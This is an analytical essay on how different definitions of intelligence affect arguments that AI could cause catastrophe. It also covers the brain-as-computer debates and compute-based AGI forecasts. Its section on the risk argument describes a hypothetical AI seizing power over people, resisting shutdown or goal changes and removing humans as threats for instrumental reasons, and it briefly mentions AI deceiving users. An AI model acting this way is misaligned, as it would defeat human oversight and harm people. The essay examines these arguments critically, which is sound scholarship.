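# How the Definition of Intelligence Shapes Arguments about AI Risk

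## Where arguments about AI risk use the word intelligence

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, rest on claims about intelligence. Proponents hold that machines can have it, that it can grow, that it gives power, and that it does not by itself make an agent's goals good. But philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists use the word for several different things, and a claim that is plausible about one may be false about another.

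The same problem affects judgments about existing systems. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, suggested that his company's new model GPT-6 Astra might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Two Australian researchers disputed this in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. Toby Walsh expected Astra to fail at trivial tasks an eight-year-old can do, and Rebecca Johnson said no definition of AGI is stable enough to support the claim.

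### AGI and superintelligence

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland was the first to use the term AGI, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about technologies that could upset military planning. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could take over practically any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports this definition and also traces the term's second origin. In 2001 the AI researcher Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, proposed the same phrase as a book title. The book's co-editor, Goertzel, recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that his working title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, and that he did not much love Legg's suggestion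 but preferred it to the alternatives.

The book's definition requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve complex problems in a variety of contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when its makers built it. Unlike Gubrud's, it does not mention the human brain. A modest machine that kept learning new kinds of task might meet the book's definition while falling far short of Gubrud's. A very fast, very knowledgeable machine that could learn nothing after its release might nearly meet Gubrud's definition but fail the book's.

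The meaning of "AGI" has drifted further since. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which makes the labour market part of the definition. In a September 2026 interview with Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean something far beyond human ability, or a machine with a soul. He treats generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. He thinks the first large language models were general, though barely articulate, and on that basis he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. In the loosest common sense, AGI is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, but anyone who announces its arrival still has to specify which abilities, and how well the system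 must perform.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the word "superintelligence" to any intellect whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reserves it for a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Bostrom's definition refers to performance across many domains, whereas Chalmers's comparison requires a single scale for mice, people and machines. Chalmers explicitly assumes, for the sake of argument, that intelligence is a real property and that one system can have more of it than another.

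### The argument for catastrophic risk

Proponents word the argument in different ways, but most versions contain the following steps. Italics mark each use of the word.

1. Machines can reach human *intelligence* and pass it.
2. Machine *intelligence* can then increase quickly, because designing AI is itself work that takes *intelligence*.
3. Much greater *intelligence* gives a system power over outcomes, including power over people who would like to stop it.
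4. *Intelligence* does not fix a system's final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake.
5. So a system could combine great power with goals whose pursuit would be disastrous for people.

Of these steps, writers give the most attention to the claims that machines can match people and then improve on themselves. Chalmers devotes a long chain of numbered premises to them. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence. In three days, this program went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human player, without seeing a single human game. Its skill passed through the human range without stopping. How much this shows about intelligence depends on whether intelligence resembles skill at Go, where the rules never change and the program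 can play itself millions of times.

Writers often give the least argument for the claim about power. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes it in part of a sentence: superintelligent systems might decide to end human existence, and "given their superior intelligence, they will have the power to do so". In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument in order to criticise it. They include power in the premise that superintelligent AI "would be out of human control", and the reason they report is that people find it hard to control anything more intelligent than themselves. That may well be right, but it is a substantial claim about the world that neither Bostrom's nor Chalmers's definition of superintelligence contains.

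The claim about goals is called the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) introduced it in *The Superintelligent Will*, and it holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", or instrumental intelligence for short. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two perpendicular, or "orthogonal", axes of a graph on which nearly every point stands for a possible agent. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that it may be hard in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal. Whether the thesis is true, and whether it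 stays true for richer kinds of intelligence, is a separate dispute.

Most of the goals on Bostrom's graph do not mention people, but he argues that a system with such a goal could still threaten them. His explanation depends on the difference between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues only as a means. For someone who works overtime to pay for a concert ticket, the money is an instrumental goal and the music might be a final one. Bostrom argues that very different final goals lead to similar instrumental goals. For example, a system whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more computers and energy. People might switch it off, and they occupy resources that it could use. In many situations, the system would therefore have a reason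 to remove them as a threat, even if it had no hostility towards them.

The conclusion uses the word "could", so the argument shows at most that the outcome is possible. Researchers at MIRI go further and hold that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. To support "very likely", the researchers add the premises that developers train AI systems without understanding what goes on inside them and that current training methods are bad at instilling a chosen goal. Whether these engineering premises are true does not depend on how intelligence is defined.

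### Four questions for any concept of intelligence

The word "intelligence" is absent from the conclusion. It serves only to connect the earlier steps, and it can do that only if it means the same thing in each of them. Müller and Cannon argue that it does not. To escape human control, they think, a machine would need general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is the right one. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which takes the goal as given. They accept both premises, each with its own meaning of the word, and conclude that the premises do not combine into a valid argument. (They still think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly.)

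One can use their test without agreeing with them. Any proposed concept of intelligence must be checked against four questions, one for each step of the argument that uses the word: whether machines can have it, whether it can grow by improving itself, whether it gives power, and whether it constrains goals. The argument for catastrophic risk requires a yes to the first three and a no to the fourth, all for the same concept.

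Two deliberately crude concepts of intelligence show how this can fail. If intelligence were skill at chess, machines would have plenty of it, and it would not limit what else a system might aim at. But skill at chess does not make a program better at writing chess programs, and it gives no power beyond the board. MIRI makes a related point about Stockfish, the leading chess program, which pursues its goal relentlessly but is not a superintelligence. If intelligence were instead wisdom, including sound judgement about what is worth wanting, an intelligent machine might have great influence. But wisdom in this sense constrains goals by definition, so the argument fails at that point. Proponents need a concept of intelligence on which being intelligent gives an agent power over the world without restricting its goals.

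### What a system does, how it does it, and whether it is conscious

People who disagree about whether a machine is intelligent are often answering different questions. One may be asking what the system can do, another how it does it, and a third whether it has conscious experience.

Most writers on AI risk define intelligence by what a system does. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares intelligence to engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but all are engines because they turn other forms of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise count a system as intelligent if it does the work of intelligence, which they divide into predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome. Burnell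 and colleagues also focus on what a system accomplishes, whatever its mechanism, and propose testing AI systems on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. They distinguish a system's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. A system may be able to deceive its users but rarely do so, and a test of ability alone would not reveal that.

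How a system works still matters to anyone who wants to predict it. Musser gives the example of people who lose their language through brain damage but can often still do mathematics, play chess or compose music, because language is a distinct faculty in humans. Agüera y Arcas says language models have no clean separation between linguistic ability and reasoning. If he is right, what psychologists know about which human abilities go together and which are separate is an unreliable guide to machines, even where a machine's answers look just like a person's.

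Consciousness is the easiest of these matters to set aside when judging danger. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a system could reproduce human behaviour and still have no mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he also thinks the argument about risk can proceed without settling the question. For this argument, he defines intelligence by behaviour alone, reasoning that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. This seems right as a reply to anyone who accepts that machines could produce such outputs. It doesn't answer a critic who thinks machines would never produce them because they lack real understanding, and who therefore denies that machines can reach human intelligence even in the behavioural sense.

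### Language models, algorithms and universal machines

Whether machines can have intelligence depends partly on what computers can do. Systems such as GPT-6 Astra have a language model at their core. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Training gradually adjusts the model's many internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. Developers then usually train the model further on tasks with checkable answers and on people's preferences between responses. No programmer writes the rules that determine which words the finished model produces, but it still computes each word through a very long series of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it is an algorithm.

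An algorithm, such as long multiplication, is a finite list of instructions precise enough to follow without judgement or insight. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing made the idea exact by imagining a simple machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule covers one combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head, and specifies the symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and the next state. A machine that adds one to a number written as a row of strokes needs only two rules. It moves right when it reads a stroke, and it writes a stroke and stops when it reads a blank square.

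Turing then showed that a single machine of this kind can do the work of all the others. This universal Turing machine reads a description of another machine, along with that machine's input, from its tape and simulates that machine step by step. An ordinary laptop is universal in the same sense, except that its memory is finite. This is why the same hardware can run a chess program or a language model. Universality does not guarantee speed, however, and a computer that can carry out an algorithm in principle may need longer than the age of the universe to finish.

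According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can complete any calculation that a person could complete by following fixed rules with unlimited time and paper. Nobody can prove this as a theorem, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea. Mathematicians accept it largely because the many attempts to define such calculation, including those of Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, all led to the same class of problems. Some well-defined problems lie outside that class. For example, no Turing machine can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. The thesis leaves open whether thinking is calculation by fixed rules. If it is, a computer with enough time and memory could do any thinking that a brain does.

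## What it means to say that the brain is a computer

Neuroscientists and philosophers who disagree over whether thinking is calculation by fixed rules often ask whether the brain is a computer. The question has at least five meanings, and someone who says yes to one may reasonably say no to another:

- The brain resembles a digital stored-program machine, such as a laptop. A machine of this kind keeps instructions and data in its memory as strings of discrete symbols, and a processor fetches the instructions and carries them out in order.
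- The brain is universal. With enough time and memory, it could compute any function that a Turing machine can compute.
- The brain processes information. Some of its states carry information about the world, and it turns them into other states that guide what the body does.
- Mental states are computational states. To hold a belief or feel a pain is to be in a certain state of a computation that the brain carries out. This is a strong form of computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation carried out by the brain.
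- A computer could simulate the brain. A suitable program could reproduce the brain's behaviour, whether or not the brain is itself a computer. This is simulability.

A pocket calculator, a thermostat and a weather simulation show how these claims differ. A basic calculator computes, but it isn't universal, because its owner cannot program it to play chess. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a coil of two metals that moves as the room cools, until it closes a switch and turns on the heating. The coil's position carries information about the temperature, and the thermostat acts on that information without a stored program. A computer can simulate how pressure, temperature and wind will change over the next few days, but few people conclude from this that the atmosphere is a computer. Most of the published dispute concerns the first four claims, although the case for machine intelligence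 requires at most that a computer can simulate the brain.

### Universal machines and programmable machines

Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who work on both neuroscience and AI, argued in 2022 that the dispute is only about words. Scholars outside computer science tend to use "computer" for something like a laptop, which works through discrete symbols one step at a time. Brains are not computers in this sense, since they do a vast number of things at once and store information in patterns spread over many neurons. But computer scientists also speak of quantum computers and DNA computers, which work very differently from laptops. Richards and Lillicrap think computer scientists use the word for any physical machinery that could, in theory, compute every computable function. Richards and Lillicrap chose this definition partly because a looser one would include a thrown ball, which follows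 a curve that a computable function describes but can't be made to compute anything else.

They hold that the brain is literally a computer in the computer scientist's sense, for two main reasons. A person with pencil and paper could work through any program, given enough time and energy. Networks of artificial neurons can also compute any computable function, so real neural circuits, which are presumably at least as capable, can too.

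The argument from artificial networks depends on which networks are meant. *Turing complete neural computation based on synaptic plasticity* reports that the power of neural network models ranges from that of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, to that of a Turing machine and beyond. The neural networks that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943, which first connected neurons with Turing's work, are at the bottom of this range. *The Computational Theory of Cognition* describes them as Turing machines without tapes, so the pencil and paper in the other argument are important because they supply the tape.

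The neuroscientist Romain Brette rejects the definition itself. *Brains as Computers* (Brette, 2022) argues that a computer is something programmable, so anyone who calls the brain a computer should be able to identify its programs and explain who or what changes them. Brette gives the example of an enormous pile of electronic components. For any computable function, someone could in theory wire the components into a circuit that computes it, but the pile is not a computer unless an engineer adds machinery that assembles circuits according to a user's instructions. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield could say what programs the brain, because he believed that a separate mind does, but most neuroscientists reject that kind of dualism. Brette thinks it is only a metaphor to say that evolution or learning programs the brain. Evolution selects among random changes and does not write instructions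 for a purpose. Learning changes the connections between neurons, but it follows particular biological rules, and a cat, for example, cannot program itself to play chess.

In 2022, Brette allowed that an educated person who follows written instructions might be a computer in a literal but trivial sense. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* from his 2026 book, he denies that even a person is programmable. His earlier position seems to fit the facts better, because someone who can follow the written steps of long multiplication can usually follow another procedure on request, and that is much of what it means to be programmable.

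If Richards and Lillicrap are right about universality, a brain can do whatever a Turing machine can do. But whether machines can be intelligent depends on the converse, whether a machine can do whatever a brain can do. A person might be able to follow every algorithm and also have abilities that no algorithm captures, as the physicist Roger Penrose believes. *The brain is a computer is a brain* (2021) similarly separates the metaphor that the brain is a computer, which neuroscientists debate, from the metaphor that the computer is a brain, which people often use when explaining AI to the public.

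### Information and control

Almost everyone agrees that brains process information, but this does not establish that they compute. In *Computation vs. Information Processing*, the philosophers Piccinini and Scarantino distinguish three kinds of information. Shannon information measures how surprising a signal is, regardless of its meaning. A signal with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. If one signal has a probability of 0.9999 and its only alternative has a probability of 0.0001, the likely signal carries about 0.00014 bits and the unlikely one about 13.3. A string of gibberish can therefore carry more Shannon information than the word "avocado". Natural information rests on a reliable physical connection, such as the one between smoke and fire. Non-natural information, such as the content of a sentence, can rest on convention alone and, unlike natural information, can be false.

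A computer can multiply two numbers that its user typed at random, although the digits carry no information about its surroundings. Conversely, a device that turns digits into a continuous electrical signal processes information without performing a digital computation. Piccinini and Scarantino conclude that a theory of the mind needs separate evidence that the mind computes and that it processes information.

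The neuroscientist Paul Cisek raises a different objection, that information processing is a true but unhelpful description of what brains do. In *Beyond the computer metaphor*, Cisek (1999) argued that describing behaviour as the computation of a response to a stimulus omits half of a loop, because animals also act to change what they perceive. He developed the point in his part of a joint paper, *In search for an alternative to the computer metaphor of the mind* (Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues, 2022). Cars process energy, he writes, but someone who knew only that would not understand windscreen wipers, because the purpose of a car is to move people around. The purpose of a brain is to control behaviour so that the animal stays fed, warm and safe.

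Cisek's best example is a baseball player running to catch a high ball. The player watches the ball, runs forward if their gaze starts to drop and backward if it starts to rise, and keeps level with the ball from side to side. Experiments that altered players' vision in virtual reality indicate that people use this method, which doesn't involve predicting where the ball will land. It is much simpler than the process the information-processing view might suggest, in which the brain works out the ball's position, estimates its path, predicts the landing point and then plans a run there. Each of those calculations is difficult and sensitive to error.

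Cisek also points out that signals from the eyes can reach brain areas associated with movement within 50 milliseconds, well before areas associated with recognising objects respond. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain works in a fixed sequence from perception through thought to action. It is a good reason to doubt that the brain is organised like a conventional program, but not to doubt that a machine could do what the brain does. The player's method would make a very short program for a robot, and Cisek grants that a control system is a special case of a system that turns inputs into outputs.

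### Whether mental states are computational states

Computationalism is a theory of what mental states and thinking are, which is a stronger claim than that the brain handles information. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that a mental state is like one of the internal states in a Turing machine's table of rules. On this view, a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, not by the material it is made of. Pain would be whatever state typically results from damage to the body and causes distress and attempts to escape, so a creature without neurons could have it. Jerry Fodor added that the mind has a symbolic "language of thought", which expresses the rules the mind follows much as a programming language does (Eliasmith, 2003). On this account, thinking is the manipulation of these symbols according to their form.

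If this is right, a machine that runs the right program has a mind, which settles whether machines can have intelligence. But the evidence from neuroscience does not favour the digital version of the theory. Neurons communicate largely by spikes, brief electrical pulses that either occur or do not. McCulloch and Pitts took this as a sign that the brain is digital. Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, argue that the brain is neither digital nor analog. Digital computation operates on strings of digits, which are states whose types the system can reliably distinguish. Analog computation, in their sense, operates on continuously varying quantities. Trains of spikes are not continuous, because they consist of separate pulses. They are not strings of digits either, because what usually matters is the rate or exact timing of the spikes,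 and both vary by degrees.

Piccinini and Bahar still say that the brain computes in a generic sense. A system computes in this sense if its function is to transform signals by a rule that depends only on differences within the signals, such as their rate, and not on what the signals are made of. Neural computation would then be a third kind, with its own mathematics. In *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation*, Piccinini writes that informed researchers now more or less agree that neural computation is not, in general, digital.

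Maley and Piccinini agree less about the word "analog". Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, calls a representation analog if one magnitude stands for another, even when the magnitude changes in steps. His example is a moth that hears a hunting bat. Neurons in the moth's ear fire faster as the sound grows louder. At low firing rates the moth turns away from the sound, and at high rates it dives or tumbles erratically. The firing rate represents the loudness, so Maley counts the process as analog computation. Piccinini, in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, accepts Maley's main conclusion given that definition of "analog", and their remaining difference is mostly about how to use the word.

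None of this prevents a digital computer from imitating the process. A digital recording stores a sound wave as a list of numbers, and with enough numbers, a listener cannot tell the recording from the original. A program can likewise represent the timing of spikes as finely as its memory allows.

### Rocks, walls and thermostats

Another objection is that computationalism is empty because everything computes. Putnam, who had turned against his earlier theory, gave a version of this objection in 1988. Suppose a simple machine alternates between two states for six minutes, in the order ABABAB. A rock warming in the sun also passes through a series of physical states during those six minutes. If we label its states during minutes one, three and five "A" and its states during minutes two, four and six "B", the rock goes through ABABAB as well. Putnam argued that the same method works for any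 such machine. John Searle similarly claimed that some pattern of moving molecules in the wall behind him must match the structure of the word processor WordStar. If a rock carries out every computation, saying that a brain carries out one explains nothing.

Most replies restrict which mappings count. One restriction is that a mapping must also hold for inputs the system could have received but didn't. A calculator that shows 63 for 7 × 9 would have shown 56 if someone had pressed 7 × 8, whereas the mapping for the rock covers only a single run. In work from the 1990s, Chalmers required mappings to meet this condition, and also required the parts of a complex computation to correspond to separate parts of the physical system.

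Maley uses representation to restrict the mapping. Someone who rubs out the top half of "86" on a blackboard has manipulated a representation of a number but has not computed anything. A digital computer might represent 86 as eight voltages that stand for 01010110. Changing the voltages in the right way is computing, but heating the circuit with a hair dryer is not. On Maley's account, a physical system computes when it contains a mechanism that responds only to the properties that do the representing, and changes only those. Experiments would have to determine whether a brain meets this condition.

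In *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) add the requirement that a computer have a user. In their theory, a physical system computes when something uses it to find the result of an abstract process, as a person uses a calculator to find a sum. The user need not be conscious, or even alive. They conclude that a thermostat's controller computes the difference between the actual and desired temperatures, with the heater as the user (strictly, as a stand-in for the engineer who designed it). But the heating system as a whole is not a computer, because it produces a warm room rather than an answer.

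Brette would not accept even the claim about the controller without further argument, because he holds that feedback systems are not, in general, algorithms. The planets obey laws without carrying out a finite list of elementary operations, and he thinks the same is true of the centrifugal governor, which uses spinning weights to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. Horsman and colleagues reply that the governor computes for the same reason as the thermostat. So the restrictions exclude the rock but do not settle whether simple controllers compute.

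Computationalists need to settle cases such as Putnam's rock, because their theory requires a fact about which computation a brain performs. Whether a brain can be simulated does not depend on how those cases are settled. To write down Putnam's mapping between the rock and a machine, someone must already know every state the machine goes through, so nobody can learn anything new by using the rock. A program that imitates a brain must produce the right behaviour for inputs its makers did not foresee, and other people can check whether it does.

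### Chalmers's emulation argument

In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers gave an argument for human-level AI that avoids most of these disputes. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

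"AI" here means AI of at least human level, and "before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are things that would stop people from using the capacity, such as a global disaster or a decision not to build such systems.

When Chalmers uses the premise that the brain is a machine, he means only that it is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as other organs appear to be. Such a machine need not be digital, universal or programmable. Even the solar system, Brette's example of something that is not algorithmic, would count. Anyone who rejects the premise must hold that something in the brain does not follow laws, or that the mind affects behaviour from outside the physical world.

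Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers supports the second premise mainly by arguing that physical processes can be simulated as closely as one likes. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical behaviour of a neuron's membrane, is a small example. A computer solves the equations in short time steps, but Brette points out that the membrane takes no such steps. This is a reason to deny that the neuron runs the algorithm, but the simulation can still be accurate.

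Weather simulations show how much accuracy an emulation would need. Small errors in the measurements grow until, after a couple of weeks, the simulated weather no longer matches the real weather day by day, though it still has plausible storms in plausible places. Similarly, an emulated brain might not say what the original person would have said on a given afternoon, but still behave like a capable person. Cisek's work suggests that, if behaviour is a loop, the emulation also needs a body and surroundings, real or simulated, so that its actions affect what it perceives.

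The second premise is the most doubtful of the three, because it claims both that the brain can be emulated in principle and that people will be able to do it within a certain time. If Penrose is right that the brain relies on physical processes that no algorithm can reproduce, an ordinary computer could not emulate it. Chalmers answers that people might then build artificial systems that use the same processes. Even if emulation is possible in principle, that does not establish when it will be achieved, because it may require measurements of the brain that nobody can make or more computing power than anyone has.

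Critics of the third premise again appeal to the weather, arguing that a simulated brain need not think, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. But a simulated calculator gives real sums, because a sum is the same whatever produces it. If intelligence is a matter of behaviour, as Chalmers defines it for this purpose, it is more like arithmetic than like rain. An emulated engineer who produced a sound design for a bridge would have produced a real design, even if Searle is right that such a system might understand nothing.

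### Building AI without copying the brain

Human-level AI might not require brain emulation. Aircraft depend on the same physics of lift as birds, but they have rigid wings and engines, and their designers did not first have to reproduce feathers or muscles. Engineers might likewise build a machine that does what people do by thinking, without simulating any neurons. Developers built today's language models without scanning anyone's brain, and the artificial neurons in them are far simpler than real ones. Even if some feature of the brain turned out to be impossible to simulate, it would not follow that intelligent behaviour depends on it.

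The brain is a physical system with human intelligence, so a sufficiently faithful emulation of it should have that intelligence too. A new design comes with no such assurance, so people have to judge it by what it can do. It may also have very different strengths, just as an airliner is much faster than any bird but can't land on a branch.

How a machine is built also affects what goals it would have. A faithful emulation of a person would presumably begin with that person's goals, good or bad. A system built on other principles might behave just as intelligently without sharing any of those goals.

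## Using brains and evolution to predict AI

Forecasters have long used the brain to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need, even if the AI doesn't emulate a brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, and he predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed by then, but human-level AI did not follow. Later forecasters made more careful estimates of the same kind and also considered the computing needed to train a system, not just to run it.

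### How much computing power matches a brain

Carlsmith (2020) wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He consulted more than 30 experts and measured computation in floating-point operations, each a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers.

The estimates he trusts most are based on how many operations a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to do the same tasks. A rough version starts with the brain's synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, which number perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. An average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each spike,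 it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Carlsmith compared this range with the results of other methods. One method took a part of the nervous system whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scaled up to the whole brain. He gave this less weight, partly because the rest of the brain may not be like the retina. Another used physics to set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, and if every operation erases at least one bit, it cannot perform more operations than that. He also discussed estimates based on how much information moves around the brain, but did not vet them.

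Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and he thinks it unlikely (under 10 percent) that more than 10²¹ is needed. Both figures assume the right software, which may be very hard to create. They are also estimates of what would be enough, and a machine that worked differently from the brain might need less. In 2020 a V100 chip, which cost about $10,000, could already perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10¹⁷. If Carlsmith is roughly right, something other than a lack of raw speed kept the machines of 2020 from matching people.

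### A lifetime of computation

Training an AI system takes far more computation than using it once, because training involves running it a great many times. The simplest estimate of the training needed treats a person's upbringing as a training run. Someone aged about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds, so the sum is:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Developers passed this figure years ago. Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train PaLM, a language model it announced in 2022, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. As of 2026, the largest known training run is for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 500 times the lifetime figure and five times the 10²⁶ implied by the top of Carlsmith's range. But if a brain's work required 10²¹ operations a second, a lifetime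 would take 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times as many as Grok 4's training.

The comparison weakens one reason to doubt that machines can match people, namely that the computation would be too expensive. It does not show that Grok 4 is as intelligent as an adult, let alone 500 times as well educated. PaLM had more than a lifetime's computation by this measure but could not do most adults' jobs, so the amount of computation alone is not sufficient. The comparison also leaves out what evolution did before the person was born. A newborn's brain already has a structure that helps it learn to see, move and talk, whereas a language model usually starts its training from random numbers.

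### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, drew on his work for a much more elaborate forecast, also in 2020. She defined her target by its effects rather than its intelligence, asking when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies, running in large numbers, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

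To estimate the computation required, Cotra used six "biological anchors". Epoch AI gives her median for each, assuming the algorithms of 2020, and the weight she placed on it:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
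| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computing power, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all six were much too low.

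The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model improved it. One sentence can be enough for a model that answers true-or-false questions, but it might take months for one that is learning to run a company. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast.

Her median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the simple product of 10¹⁵ and 10⁹. One reason is that human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another is that a low figure would have implied a good chance of transformative effects from systems on the scale of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and it had no such effects. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. The total of 10⁴¹ operations works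 out to about 10,000 per second for each animal over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons.

Cotra then projected when someone could afford the computation. She assumed that its price would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on a single training run could rise to 1 percent of the largest economy's output. The model gave a probability of about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. She chose 2050 as her median.

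### How the forecast compares with events

That date now looks too late to most people who make such forecasts. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander found that Cotra had been right about a lot. She expected progress to come from ever larger amounts of computation, and her projections for spending and chip prices were close. Her big mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3. Effective computation (the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to growth of about 140,000-fold and 600-fold.

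Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of programs that classify images, which found that by 2019, matching a well-known 2012 program took 44 times less computation. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can optimise more directly for a narrow test like image classification. Later research indicated that efficiency instead improves faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover. She had acknowledged spending less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

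If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 until Grok 4 appeared in 2025, its training was equivalent to roughly 10²⁹ operations using 2020 algorithms. This is above Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, but Grok 4 did not cause a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which is evidence against that anchor. The figure is still about a thousand times below her short-horizon median, so it is too early to tell much about the other anchors.

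Cotra has revised her views repeatedly. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to do most AI research would be transformative enough. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10 percent chance to near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. In March she wrote there that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Part of the apparent shift in timing comes from a change in what she was predicting, since a system that automates AI research may not yet have transformed the economy.

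### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thought they use computation just as differently, and that the comparison seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either one turns operations into thought. He added that the computation an AI needs falls as its designers learn more, at a rate nobody can plot, and that biology provides only one data point, from a process that had no designer. He also expected researchers to look for cheaper methods instead of waiting until the 2050s to afford an expensive one.

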